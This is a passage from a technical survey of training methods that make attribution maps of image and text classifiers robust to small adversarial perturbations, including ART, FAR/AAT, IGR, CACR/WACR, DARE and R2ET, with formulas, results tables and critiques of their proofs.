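minimize over θ the average of { ℓ(x̃, y) + λ · L_attr(x̃, y) }, where x̃ maximizes L_attr in the ball around x

For each batch of images, training runs as follows.

1. Add random noise of at most ε to every pixel.
2. Take three steps of projected gradient descent, each of size 1.5/255, to raise L_attr.
3. At the resulting x̃, compute the input gradients for the correct class and the runner-up, with softplus in place of ReLU.
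4. Update the weights to reduce the classification loss at x̃ plus λ times L_attr at x̃.

Singh and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and, on most datasets, ε to 8/255. More than three attack steps gave little further improvement on CIFAR-10, and larger values of λ began to reduce accuracy.

This objective compares each gradient with the image at the same point, whereas the general objectives of Ivankay and colleagues compare a clean map with a perturbed one. It relies on the image to keep the gradients at different points similar. The search targets poor alignment rather than misclassification, although the network must then classify the resulting image.

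### A loss outside the bound

The bound uses Euclidean distance but the loss uses cosine distance, and a small cosine distance does not make the bound small. For example, x = (0.6, 0.8) and a gradient of (3, 4) point in the same direction, so their cosine distance is 0, but their Euclidean distance is 4. If that is the largest such distance in the ball, the bound allows the gradient to change by 8 + ε. Singh and colleagues note in an appendix that squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance when both vectors have length one. Gradients and images do not generally have length one, however, so this relation does not apply to the bound as stated.

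Their own comparison of losses on CIFAR-10 makes the gap hard to ignore. The scores are for IG maps under IFIA.

| Penalty during training | Top-100 intersection | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the gradient itself | 75% | 0.71 |
| Euclidean distance from gradient to image (the bound) | 68% | 0.70 |
| Cosine distance from gradient to image | 91% | 0.89 |
| Triplet loss, with the lowest-scoring class as negative | 91% | 0.83 |
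| Triplet loss, with the runner-up as negative (ART) | 93% | 0.92 |

The penalty that follows the derivation performed worst, no better than plain adversarial training on the same dataset. Nearly all the improvement came from switching to cosine distance, which the derivation does not cover. Singh and colleagues believe that cosine distance helps because it avoids a mismatch in scale between images and gradients. That seems plausible, because forcing the gradient to have the same length as the image constrains how steeply the class score can rise but does not improve the map. Multiplying all the map's scores by a constant leaves their order unchanged.

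An argument with angles fits the loss better. Angles between directions also obey a triangle inequality. Suppose the gradient stays within an angle θ of the input at every point in the ball. To get from g(x) to g(x̃), one can turn from g(x) to x, then from x to x̃, and then from x̃ to g(x̃). So

angle between g(x̃) and g(x) ≤ 2θ + angle between x̃ and x

The last angle is small for colour images. If every pixel value can change by up to ε, the sine of the angle is at most ε divided by the image's root-mean-square pixel value, whatever the number of pixels. For a 32 by 32 colour image with a root-mean-square value of 0.5 and ε = 8/255, the angle is at most about 3.6°. If the mean colour is subtracted first, leaving a typical deviation of 0.25, the limit rises to about 7.2°.

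This version is valid, but it is informative only when alignment is strong. To guarantee that the two gradients in the first example are less than 90° apart, θ must be below 43.2°, which means a cosine above 0.73 everywhere in the ball. Singh and colleagues plotted the cosine on CIFAR-10 test images and found it higher for ART than for ordinary or adversarially trained networks, but average alignment at the test images does not ensure alignment throughout the ball. The three-step search used in training may also miss the worst point. The inequality therefore offers an explanation of why ART might work, but not a guarantee for any trained network.

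It also concerns input gradients, whereas the scores in the table are for IG. If the gradient pointed in the direction of the image at every point on the path from a black baseline, with a length proportional to the brightness at that point, each pixel's IG score would be proportional to the square of its value. That map would be about as stable as the image itself. But ART trains only in the ball around each image, so whether the alignment holds along the rest of the path depends on how the network generalizes.

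### Aligned gradients without a different classifier

A network can have image-like gradients for reasons unrelated to how it tells classes apart. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) pointed out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function to every class score changes all the input gradients but none of the predictions. The predicted probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so the added function cancels.

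Suppose that function is c‖x‖²/2, whose gradient is cx. For a large c, every class's gradient points almost exactly along the image. The gradient maps are then very stable, and so are the IG maps, which approach the squared pixel values. The network still classifies exactly as before, but the maps contain almost no information about what separates the classes. A reviewer asked Chen and colleagues for an example close to this one, a network with robust but wrong maps.

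The runner-up term in ART counters this shortcut. A shared function brings both gradients closer to the image, which leaves the triplet loss at about 0.69. Training can lower the loss further only by making the two gradients differ, and that difference affects predictions. At the minimum, the correct-class gradient points along the image and the runner-up's points against it, so the first minus the second also points along the image. This difference is Etmann and colleagues' g†, the gradient most directly related to the distance from the boundary.

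In practice, the runner-up term added only the last two or three points in the table. The network trained with cosine distance alone apparently did not rely on the shortcut either. Under an attack on its predictions, it correctly classified 36% of images, against 17% for the Euclidean version, and a function shared by all classes could not have produced that difference.

### Black pixels and shifted inputs

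Ivankay and colleagues raised two objections to using the image as a target. First, a black pixel has the value zero, so it adds nothing to the product of image and gradient, whatever its gradient. They concluded that ART provides no training signal at black pixels, which make up most of an image of a handwritten digit. Second, ART favours large gradients at white pixels, where saturation tends to make gradients small.

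The claim about black pixels is too strong for a cosine loss. Etmann and colleagues had already noted that the gradient in black regions still affects alignment, because the formula divides by the gradient's length. For the image (1, 0), a gradient of (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6, and reducing the 4 to 0 raises the cosine to 1. Training therefore usually pushes the gradient at black pixels towards zero. But zero may be the wrong target, because empty space on the left side of a digit helps distinguish a 3 from an 8, and a faithful map might need to give that space a high score.

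The other objection is that the target depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Programmers can store pixel values from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1, and a network can compensate exactly by adjusting its first layer. Changing the scale this way changes the direction of the image but not the direction of the gradient. With values from 0 to 1, an image of one black and one white pixel is (0, 1), and its cosine similarity with a gradient in the direction (0, 1) is 1. On the other scale, the same image is (−1, 1), and the similarity drops to 0.71. Nielsen and colleagues list insensitivity to such constant shifts among the requirements for an attribution method, and ART's loss does not have this property.

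Ivankay and colleagues tested ART on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which both have images with black backgrounds. They trained with pixel values from 0 to 1 and again with −1 to 1. For comparison, they used their own loss, AAT, which keeps the IG maps of clean and perturbed images correlated and does not use the image as a target. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Training | MNIST top-50 | MNIST Kendall | Fashion-MNIST top-50 | Fashion-MNIST Kendall |
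|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43% | 0.10 | 43% | 0.20 |
| ART, values 0 to 1 | 52% | 0.40 | 48% | 0.60 |
| ART, values −1 to 1 | 58% | 0.43 | 50% | 0.45 |
| AAT | 76% | 0.72 | 80% | 0.82 |

ART does poorly here, but the results do not show that black pixels are the reason. Rescaling the pixels to the range from −1 to 1 gives black pixels the value −1, so they contribute fully to the alignment. If zeros were the main problem, this should have closed much of the gap to AAT, but it added only 6 points on MNIST and 2 on Fashion-MNIST, where Kendall's correlation fell. Ivankay and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the arbitrary choice of range, since alignment with a background of −1 requires negative gradients there.

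The size of the perturbations may matter more. Ivankay and colleagues allowed changes of 0.3 per pixel on MNIST, about ten times as much as on CIFAR-10. If a digit's white strokes cover a tenth of the picture, raising the black pixels to 0.3 and lowering the white ones to 0.7 turns the image vector by about 52°, so even a perfectly aligned gradient could turn that far. The image is a good target for the gradient only if the attack cannot move the image much, and on MNIST the attack can move it a lot. If pixels are scaled from −1 to 1 and the perturbation is rescaled too, the largest possible turn for such a digit is about 25°, which fits the modest improvement.

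Singh and colleagues could answer both objections with results on colour images. Ivankay and colleagues trained ART themselves on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, and it kept 92% of the top pixels, slightly better than AAT's 91%. Singh and colleagues also standardized their CIFAR-10 images, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A pixel is then zero if it has the average colour, not if it is black, and photographs rarely contain large areas of exactly average colour. Standardizing also removes any constant shift in the original pixel values. It gives everyone the same target, though the target is no less arbitrary, because subtracting the mean is itself a choice.

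Another objection also applies to photographs. Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020) argued in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* that ART fails when the object is darker than its surroundings or when other parts of the picture are bright. In both cases, matching the image moves attribution away from the object. Balasubramanian also co-wrote the ART paper. Standardizing helps with dark objects because it gives them large negative values, and a saliency map uses absolute values, so they still stand out. A bright sky behind a medium-grey bird would still be a problem.

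Other targets could avoid some of these difficulties. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, also trained gradients with a cosine loss, but in their simplest versions the target gradient for each class points from the image towards a representative of that class, such as the average of its training images. The target is then the difference between two images, so shifting both by the same constant does not change it, and a black pixel has a nonzero target wherever the representative is not black. Ganz and colleagues were studying the robustness of predictions and measured accuracy under attack, so their experiments do not show whether such gradients make attribution maps more stable than ART does.

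## How can a loss compare two maps by correlation or angle?

ART pulls the input gradient towards the image, and the penalties of Chen and colleagues keep the loss attributions between two nearby images small. Neither approach compares the clean map with the perturbed map, although researchers test the result that way. A loss can make this comparison directly, but it needs a smooth substitute for Kendall's rank correlation and top-k intersection, because these measures change only in jumps. If two features have scores of 5 and 4, raising the 4 to 4.9 changes neither measure, and only a rise past 5 can. The measures therefore give gradient descent no direction in which to move the weights.

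### Pearson's correlation and cosine similarity

Ivankay and colleagues replaced the rank measures with Pearson's correlation coefficient. Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, used cosine similarity instead:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the Euclidean length of the map. Pearson's correlation is the same quantity after subtracting each map's mean from its scores. Both run from −1 to 1 and change smoothly with the scores. The table compares the map (1, 2, 3) with four others.

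| Other map | L1 distance | Pearson | Cosine | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 20, 30) | 54 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (11, 12, 13) | 30 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | 6 | 1 | 0.38 | 1 |
| (1, 3, 2) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.33 |

The map (10, 20, 30) is ten times the original, so its correlation and cosine are both 1, although the L1 distance is 54. A loss based on either measure constrains the map's direction but not its magnitude. The L1 distance is smallest for (1, 3, 2), the only map in the table that changes the order of the features. Wang and Kong found the same mismatch on real IG maps. Three perturbed maps, all at an L1 distance of 0.7 from the original, had very different Kendall correlations, and those with higher Kendall correlations also had higher cosines.

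Whether magnitude should count depends on how people use the map. Software normally rescales the scores before drawing a heatmap, so (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) produce the same picture. Joo, Jeong and colleagues based their 2023 loss on this observation in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*. Someone who only wants to know which features matter most doesn't need the magnitude either. But by completeness, the IG scores add up to the change in the class score, which is 6 for the first map and 60 for the second. Anyone who reads the scores as amounts, or compares them between images, needs the magnitude. The class score also determines the prediction, so a loss on direction alone does little to protect the prediction.

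Pearson's correlation is also unchanged by a constant shift, because it subtracts each map's mean. The maps (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 3) have a Pearson's correlation of 1, and a Kendall's correlation of 1, even though the first feature counts against the class in the first map and in favour of it in the second. This matters less for image-sized IG maps in which positive and negative scores largely cancel, because the mean is close to zero and the two smooth measures nearly agree.

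### FAR, AAT and AdvAAT

Ivankay and colleagues named their two general training objectives FAR, short for "framework for attributional robustness". The first is a regularizer, which penalizes the map separately from the prediction, and the second is a joint loss, which puts both terms inside one search. Either can compare the perturbed map with any target map, such as an expert's markings of the relevant region in each image. Ivankay and colleagues used the clean map as the target in all their experiments because datasets seldom include such markings.

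The map A can come from any smooth attribution method, and the dissimilarity D can be any smooth measure, so several earlier objectives are special cases.

| Objective | Form | Map A | Dissimilarity D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | joint loss, λ = 0 | none needed | none needed |
| IG-NORM | regularizer | IG with the clean image as baseline | L1 distance |
| IG-SUM-NORM | joint loss | IG with the clean image as baseline | L1 distance |
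| ART | regularizer | each pixel's share of the cosine between gradient and image, correct class minus runner-up | log(1 + exp(−sum of A)) |
| AAT | regularizer | IG with a black baseline | (1 − Pearson) / 2 |
| AdvAAT | joint loss | IG with a black baseline | (1 − Pearson) / 2 |

FAR describes some of these losses only loosely. IG-NORM attributes the classification loss to the pixels, so A has to be an attribution of the loss instead of a class score. ART fits less well. Its "map" is a list of terms that add up to a difference between two cosines, and its target is zero. D is log 2 when the map equals that target and falls as the map's sum rises above zero, but a dissimilarity should grow as the map moves away from its target. The published version of ART also classifies the perturbed image, while FAR's regularizer classifies the clean one. FAR is therefore better understood as a way to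 lay out the choices than as a theory of why these losses work.

AAT and AdvAAT are the new entries. (The letters stand for adversarial attributional training, and "Adv" marks the version that also trains the prediction against attack.) In full, they are

AAT: minimize over θ the average of { ℓ(x, y) + λ · max PCL[IG(x̃), IG(x)] }

AdvAAT: minimize over θ the average of max { ℓ(x̃, y) + λ · PCL[IG(x̃), IG(x)] }

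with PCL = 1 − (Pearson + 1)/2. PCL is 0 for perfectly correlated maps, ½ for uncorrelated ones and 1 for reversed ones.

Both maps in PCL start from a black picture, so PCL can penalize changes that IG-NORM does not. For the function min(1, 2·max(x₁, x₂)), the IG map can reverse while the IG-NORM penalty stays at zero. The two maps then have a Pearson correlation of −1, which gives PCL its largest possible value.

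Ivankay and colleagues started from ordinarily trained networks and fine-tuned them with these losses, using seven attack steps per image. They also changed the softplus substitution. Earlier attacks ran on a smoothed copy of the network, whose maps differ somewhat from those of the real one. Ivankay and colleagues kept the ReLUs for the predictions and the maps, and used the softplus curve only for the second derivatives:

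β · σ(βz) · (1 − σ(βz))

where z is the input to the ReLU, σ is the S-shaped logistic function and β again sets how sharply the curve bends. The attack then works on the maps that users would actually see. It remains sensitive to β, however. At extreme values the second derivatives vanish, the search finds no harmful perturbation, and a fragile network looks robust.

On Fashion-MNIST, Ivankay and colleagues raised the weight λ from 0 to 1.5. The maps became more stable until λ reached about 1, after which the gains levelled off. With AdvAAT, adversarial accuracy fell as λ rose.

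### Does a smaller angle mean a better rank correlation?

Ivankay and colleagues called Pearson's correlation a good proxy for the rank measures but gave no proof. Wang and Kong tried to supply one for cosine similarity. Their loss, the integrated gradients regularizer (IGR), is an addition to any form of adversarial training:

minimize over θ the average of { L(x̃, y) + λ · (1 − cos[IG(x), IG(x̃)]) }

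Here L is the loss of the underlying method. Wang and Kong used plain adversarial training and two variants, TRADES and MART. TRADES also penalizes differences between the predicted probabilities for the clean and perturbed versions of an image, and MART strengthens that penalty for images that the network classifies poorly.

A higher cosine does not always come with a higher rank correlation. For example, if the clean map is (10, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9), the perturbed map (10, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1) has a cosine of 0.9996 with it but a Kendall correlation of 0. The perturbed map (4, 3, 2, 1) has a cosine of only 0.83 but a Kendall correlation of 1. Pearson's correlation is also higher for the first perturbed map than for the second. One large score dominates the cosine and Pearson's correlation, and the order of the small scores hardly affects them. In an image map with a few high scores and thousands near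 zero, a cosine loss should therefore do more to preserve the top of the ranking than the rest.

Wang and Kong considered a random clean map and two perturbed maps, X and X′, all with nonnegative scores. They proved that if X can be turned into X′ by steps that each swap two scores or shrink one, and no step increases the cosine with the clean map, then the expected Kendall correlation with the clean map is at least as high for X as for X′.

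The existence of a chain is the theorem's most demanding assumption. In simulations with up to 10 features, Wang and Kong found a chain at least 80% of the time, but finding one for an image with thousands of pixels is infeasible. They expect chains to be more common in such images, because the number of possible sequences grows quickly with the number of features. The condition on signs restricts the theorem to maps of absolute values. One step of the proof also relies on two features being equally likely to have the higher clean score, which is doubtful for photographs with the object in the middle. Wang and Kong also tested the relationship directly by comparing a fixed vector of 10,000 numbers with 1,000 random ones. Cosine and Kendall's correlation rose together, while Pearson's correlation was more scattered. This is reasonable support for substituting cosine for Kendall's correlation,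 although the test used random vectors rather than attribution maps.

Wang and Kong's argument against Pearson's correlation is weaker. They point out that it is unstable for maps whose scores are nearly equal, since a tiny change can swing it from 1 to −1. For example, (1.00, 1.01, 1.02) and (1.02, 1.01, 1.00) have a Pearson correlation of −1 and a cosine of 0.9999. But their Kendall correlation is also −1, so Pearson's is the better substitute for Kendall's here. The swings could still make training erratic, which is a separate reason to prefer the cosine. When Wang and Kong added each measure to TRADES, cosine gave more stable maps on all three of their datasets.

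They also gave a geometric reason for combining the cosine with an adversarial loss. If all the IG scores are positive and the baseline's score is zero, the length of the map cannot exceed the class score. A long map therefore implies a high class score, so keeping the perturbed map long gives the network some protection against misclassification. The cosine term controls only the angle, so they relied on the adversarial loss to control the length.

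A shortcut in the training procedure may matter more than the choice of measure. Each update should use the perturbed image that turns the map furthest. To save time, Wang and Kong instead reused the image that the underlying method had already found, which is the worst one for the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues had found that the direction that most changes the map is largely orthogonal to the one that most changes the class score, so this image may be far from the worst case for the map. The shortcut might explain why IGR helped most with TRADES but slightly lowered both stability measures on MNIST when added to plain adversarial training.

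Wang and Kong connected the cosine to the kinks in ReLU networks, too. For a network with one hidden layer, random weights and images of low contrast, they showed that the cosine between two IG maps is approximately

P(active for both images) / √(P(active for x) · P(active for x̃))

where P is the probability that a hidden unit passes on a positive value. The ratio reaches 1 when both images activate the same units. Increasing the cosine should therefore discourage perturbations from switching units on or off, which is how a small step across a kink changes the gradient abruptly. The derivation covers random networks, not trained ones. In trained networks, however, this ratio was higher with IGR in every comparison, and it barely rose in two of the cases where the maps gained little, from 0.40 to 0.43 and from 0.67 to 0.69.

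None of these losses guarantees anything about a particular image. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, looked for a guarantee by changing the map instead of the training. They average the maps of many random points within a radius r of the image. When the image moves by a distance of at most ε, the two balls of random points still overlap, which limits how far the average map can shift. If h is the length of the average map and s is the largest possible shift, they conclude that the cosine between the average maps before and after the move is at least h/√(h² + s²).

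That formula appears to overstate the guaranteed cosine slightly. It gives the cosine for a shift at right angles to the map, but a shift that also points somewhat backwards turns the map further. With h = 1 and s = 0.6, the formula gives 0.86, but the smallest possible cosine is 0.80. For the guarantee to hold, such shifts would have to be ruled out. In their tests under attack, averaging made less difference than training did. Averaging the IG maps of an ordinary network raised the surviving share of top features from 47% to 53%, while a network trained with IGR kept 84% without averaging.

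### Giving pixels and classes different weights

Correlation and cosine treat each map as one vector. Sarkar and colleagues thought a loss should distinguish between pixels and between classes. They had found that maps were less stable when pixels had high scores for a wrong class, when the correct class's scores were spread evenly over the image, and when low-scored pixels changed more than high-scored ones. They designed two regularizers to address these problems.

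The class attribution-based contrastive regularizer (CACR) deals with the shape of the maps. Sarkar and colleagues compute the IG map of the perturbed image for the correct class and for the runner-up. They turn each into a probability distribution over pixels with softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total. Call these distributions P_c and P_r, and let U be the uniform distribution, which gives every pixel the same share. The regularizer is

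L_CACR = KL(U‖P_r) − KL(U‖P_c)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Minimizing it spreads the runner-up's attribution evenly and concentrates the correct class's attribution on a few pixels. The reasoning is that objects are compact and usually cover only part of the picture. As in ART, the term specifies what a good map looks like and does not compare a clean map with a perturbed one.

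Unlike a cosine loss, CACR depends on the map's scale. Multiplying the map (1, 2, 3) by 10 raises its divergence from uniform from 0.31 to 8.9. Training can therefore reduce the loss by enlarging the correct class's attributions without changing their order. Sarkar and colleagues attribute probabilities instead of raw class scores, which limits the total of the attributions to 1, but individual attributions can still be large if positive and negative ones cancel.

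The weighted attribution change regularizer (WACR) does compare maps. Let Aᵢ be the clean IG score of pixel i for the correct class, and ΔAᵢ its change under the perturbation. Then

L_WACR = Σ |ΔAᵢ| over pixels where Aᵢ and ΔAᵢ have opposite signs + Σ |Aᵢ · ΔAᵢ| over pixels where they have the same sign

A change that weakens or reverses a pixel's contribution counts in full, while one that strengthens it counts in proportion to the pixel's original score. If that score is 0.5, a drop of 0.1 counts as 0.1 and a rise of 0.1 counts as 0.05.

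The loss therefore gives little penalty to large changes in low-scored pixels, which were one of the problems that Sarkar and colleagues had set out to fix. A background pixel that rises from 0.01 to 0.51 adds a penalty of only 0.005, even though the rise could push it into the top k. They also compute ΔA with the clean image as the baseline, as Chen and colleagues did, so ΔA can miss changes in the complete map.

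The full objective is

minimize over θ the average of { ℓ(x̃, y) + λ · (L_CACR + L_WACR) }

with λ = 1. The attack that finds x̃ uses the IG-SUM-NORM criterion, because including CACR would require another IG map at every step. On three datasets, each regularizer alone gave between half and three quarters of the gain in top-k intersection that both gave together over the method of Chen and colleagues. The gap in WACR evidently did not stop it from helping, perhaps because the attack itself still looks for large changes of any kind.

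### Aligning gradients without a search

Joo and colleagues applied the cosine to input gradients. Their target was the practice of reducing the Euclidean distance between the gradients at nearby points, or the curvature that bounds this distance. A network can lower both by shrinking its gradients. Multiplying the weights of the last layer by 0.1 divides all the gradients by ten, and with them the distance, but every gradient keeps its direction and every image its predicted class. (The classification loss resists this to some extent, because smaller class scores make the network less confident.)

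Distance and angle can disagree completely. The gradients (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are only 0.14 apart but perpendicular, while (10, 0) and (10, 1) are 1 apart and differ by less than 6°. Joo and colleagues proved that the cosine distance between the gradients at x and x̃ is at most about

ε · ‖H‖ / ‖g(x̃)‖

for a small perturbation of length ε, where H is the Hessian and g the gradient. What matters for the direction of the map is therefore the curvature relative to the length of the gradient. Reducing curvature does not help if the gradient shrinks as fast.

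Their loss combines both measures:

minimize over θ the average of { ℓ(x, y) + λ₁ · ½(1 − cos[g(x + δ), g(x)]) + λ₂ · ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ }

Here g is the gradient of the correct class's score, and δ is random noise of at most ε per pixel. Training draws one δ per image at each update instead of searching for the worst one, so it makes maps stable on average and protects them only indirectly against an attacker. Skipping the search also avoids second derivatives with respect to the pixels, so the loss works on ReLU networks. Joo and colleagues still replaced every ReLU with softplus in their experiments.

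The loss includes a distance term because the cosine alone was unstable. A network could keep the gradient's direction constant throughout the ball while the gradient's length fell towards zero at the boundary, and the direction could flip just outside. Joo and colleagues also saw training fail when the cosine term had a large weight, because the maps then highlighted the edges in the picture whatever the input. These maps were extremely stable under random noise, but adding pixels back to a blank image in the order of their scores did little to restore the prediction. The maps come close to the robust but wrong ones that a reviewer had asked Chen and colleagues to show.

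With moderate weights, the combination worked better than the distance term alone. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradient maps of clean and randomly perturbed images was 0.72 for an ordinary network, 0.91 with the distance term alone and 0.93 with both terms. In 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues grouped the losses of FAR and of Sarkar and colleagues with those of Chen and colleagues as hard to scale.

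### Words instead of pixels

Text needs a different perturbation ball from images, because a word can't be changed by a small amount such as 8/255 the way a pixel can. *DARE* (Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard, 2023) adapts the FAR objectives to classifiers of medical text. It sums the attribution over each word's embedding to get one score per word, and compares two maps by their cosine.

Their perturbation set consists of texts with a few words changed. A masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanked-out words, proposes the replacements. For each dataset, they picked the model whose top five guesses most often included the original word, so that the replacements would suit medical language.

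1. Rank the words by how strongly a small change to each would alter the map.
2. Starting from the top, skip common function words and ask the language model for replacements, usually five.
3. Discard any replacement that changes the predicted label. Keep the one that moves the map furthest from the original, if it moves it further than the changes so far.
4. Stop when about 5% of the words have changed, or 0.5% for very long documents.

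If a text has several labels, the attack adds up their maps and must preserve the whole set of labels. The measure of fragility for a text s is

r(s) = max d[A(s̃), A(s)] / d_s(s̃, s)

where d is the distance between the maps and d_s is the distance in meaning between the texts, according to a separate model for medical sentences. A high r means that a small change in meaning produced a large change in the map.

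Training uses this attack in place of gradient steps on pixels. The attack drops the condition on the label and searches for the text that maximizes (1 − γ)·ℓ + γ·d. The weight update then minimizes (1 − δ)·ℓ + δ·d at that text. The constants γ and δ set how much the map term d counts in each step.

Ivankay and colleagues tested this on patients' drug reviews, research abstracts labelled with the "hallmarks of cancer" they discuss, and hospital discharge summaries from the MIMIC-III database. The table gives the results for IG maps. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, measures how well a model classifies unperturbed text.

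| Dataset | Training | Cosine after attack | r(s), lower is better | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer abstracts | Ordinary | 0.06 | 2.2 | 0.82 |
| | Adversarial | 0.46 | 1.3 | 0.78 |
| | FAR | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Drug reviews | Ordinary | 0.48 | 3.3 | 0.90 |
| | Adversarial | 0.49 | 2.8 | 0.92 |
| | FAR | 0.86 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| Discharge summaries | Ordinary | 0.00 | 2.8 | 0.64 |
| | Adversarial | 0.00 | 2.5 | 0.60 |

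FAR gave the most stable maps on both datasets where Ivankay and colleagues tried it. On the drug reviews, adversarial training barely changed the cosine, so nearly all the improvement came from the map term. On the cancer abstracts, however, FAR lowered the F1 score by 0.09. That dataset has only 1,852 texts, compared with more than 215,000 drug reviews. They report no FAR results for the discharge summaries, which average 2,500 words. They mention that the method needs a lot of GPU memory because each update stores several forward and backward passes.

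Two features of the experiment may make FAR look better than it is. Testing used the same attack and language model that generated the training texts, and Ivankay and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack could still succeed. The cosine for the FAR networks also varied widely between texts, with standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.26.

A harder problem is deciding whether the map should have stayed the same. A masked language model proposes replacement words that fit the sentence but may not be synonyms. In one drug review, changing "happier" to "anything" reversed much of an ordinary network's map, with a cosine of −0.32. This looks like fragility, because the review still describes a drug that did not help much. The attack on the FAR network changed "sexual dysfunction" to "nerve dysfunction", which is a different side effect. The cosine was 0.79, but a faithful map could reasonably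 have changed more. A stable map is clearly desirable for an imperceptible change to an image, because the image's meaning stays the same. With text, the same loss can also train a network to keep its maps fixed when the meaning has changed.

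## Can training protect the ranking of the most important features?

Correlation and cosine losses compare whole maps, but a person reading a map usually looks only at the few features with the highest scores. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, introduced a training method called R2ET that concentrates on those features. They presented a shorter version as *Robust Ranking Explanations* (2023) and a revised one at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 as *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*. (Chao Chen, the lead author, is not the Jiefeng Chen who led the work on Robust Attribution Regularization.)

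The distance between two attribution maps is a poor guide to how many top features they share, just as it is to how similar their full rankings are. In one of their examples, a perturbed map at a Euclidean distance of 0.10 from the original kept 92% of the top 50 pixels, while a closer one, at 0.07, kept only 36%.

### When can two features swap places?

Suppose feature i scores higher than feature j by a gap of h = Aᵢ − Aⱼ, and a perturbation can change either score by at most c. In the worst case, the higher score falls by c and the lower one rises by c, which leaves a gap of h − 2c. The two features therefore cannot swap if h is greater than 2c. With a gap of 0.4, changes of up to 0.15 are safe because they leave a gap of at least 0.1. Changes of 0.25 could swap the features by turning the gap into −0.1.

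The whole top k stays intact only if the rule holds for every pair with one feature inside the top k and one outside. The hardest pair is usually the feature in place k and the one just below it. In an image with hundreds or thousands of pixels, these two are often nearly tied. Chen, Guo and colleagues found that on image and brain-scan data, the first step of an attack swapped at least one pair for almost every input. For such data, training can realistically aim to keep most, but not all, of the top features.

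The rule is also cautious, because scores can move together. If both fall by 0.25, the gap is still 0.4. A sharper version follows the gap itself. Let Hᵢ be the row of the Hessian that describes how score i changes as the input moves. The gap then changes by at most ‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖ per unit of distance, so the pair cannot swap within a distance of

h / max ‖Hᵢ(x̃) − Hⱼ(x̃)‖

where the maximum runs over the perturbation ball. If the gap is 0.4 and the rate never exceeds 2, the order is safe for any perturbation in the ball of length up to 0.2.

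This result applies to any network with a smooth gradient, however it was trained, though Chen, Guo and colleagues present it as a certified guarantee for R2ET against all attacks. The safe distance may be tiny, and calculating it requires another worst-case search, this time for the largest curvature anywhere in the ball. The researchers considered training on the ratio directly, but found that the curvature in the denominator made training unstable.

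### Ranking thickness

Their alternative is a quantity called ranking thickness, which measures how well the order of two features holds up between x and a perturbed input x̃. In its original form it is a probability, the average share of the straight line from x to x̃ on which feature i scores at least as high as feature j. Like Kendall's correlation, this version changes only in jumps, so Chen, Guo and colleagues replaced it with the average gap along the line:

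Θᵢⱼ = average over x̃ of ∫₀¹ h(x + t(x̃ − x)) dt

The perturbed inputs can be chosen at random or generated by an attack. The thickness of the top k is the average of Θᵢⱼ over all k(n − k) pairs with one feature in the top k and one outside it, where n is the number of features. Because the average leaves out pairs on the same side of the cutoff, the method protects which features are in the top k, but not their order within it.

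An average gap is less informative than a probability because it can be well above zero even when the pair has swapped. For example, if the gap is 0.4 for the first three quarters of the line and −0.2 for the last quarter, the average is 0.25.

Calculating thickness still takes many perturbed inputs and many points on each line. To avoid this, Chen, Guo and colleagues derived a lower bound that uses only the clean input. For perturbations of length at most ε,

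Θᵢⱼ ≥ h − (ε/2) · ‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖

The factor of ½ appears because points on the line are, on average, halfway to x̃. A corresponding upper bound adds to h a term proportional to ε and to the largest curvature in the ball. As curvature goes to zero, both bounds approach h. Wide gaps and low curvature therefore both help, but reducing curvature alone does not protect a ranking whose gaps are narrow.

A positive lower bound does not rule out a swap. With h = 0.4, ε = 0.2 and a rate of 3, the bound on thickness is 0.1, but the gap at the end of the line could be 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

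### Training without an inner attack

R2ET turns the two parts of the bound into two penalties:

minimize over θ the average of { ℓ(x, y) − λ₁ · Σ h(x, i, j) + λ₂ · ‖H(x)‖ }

The sum runs over the same k(n − k) pairs, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the gap and curvature terms. Since x̃ does not appear in the formula, training does not require a search for a harmful perturbation. According to the paper, the penalties add two backward passes to each update.

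The saving depends on a linear approximation. The lower bound assumes that each score changes at a constant rate throughout the ball, so the loss measures curvature only at the clean image and misses any sharp bend farther out. Computing the Hessian is itself too expensive for images, so they estimate its size from the gradients at two nearby points:

‖g(x + κv) − g(x)‖ / κ

Here κ is a small step and v is the sign of the gradient, scaled to length one. The estimate captures curvature only along v, which is roughly the direction that changes the class score fastest. Ghorbani and colleagues had found that the direction that most changes the map is largely orthogonal to that one, so the estimate could miss the curvature that an attacker would use.

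Chen, Guo and colleagues also state that their objective is equivalent to a form of adversarial training, but "equivalent" is too strong. Their proof relies on the same linear approximation, and it lets the adversary choose a different perturbation for each pair of features, whereas a real attacker has to disturb all the pairs with one image.

The loss also requires a reference ranking to specify which features belong in the top k. When training starts from random weights, R2ET takes this ranking from the previous training iteration. When training starts from an ordinarily trained network, R2ET is designed to preserve that network's ranking.

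The gap term turns out to be simpler than it looks. Each top feature appears in n − k pairs with a plus sign, and each other feature appears in k pairs with a minus sign, so

Σ h = k(n − k) · (mean score of the top k − mean score of the rest)

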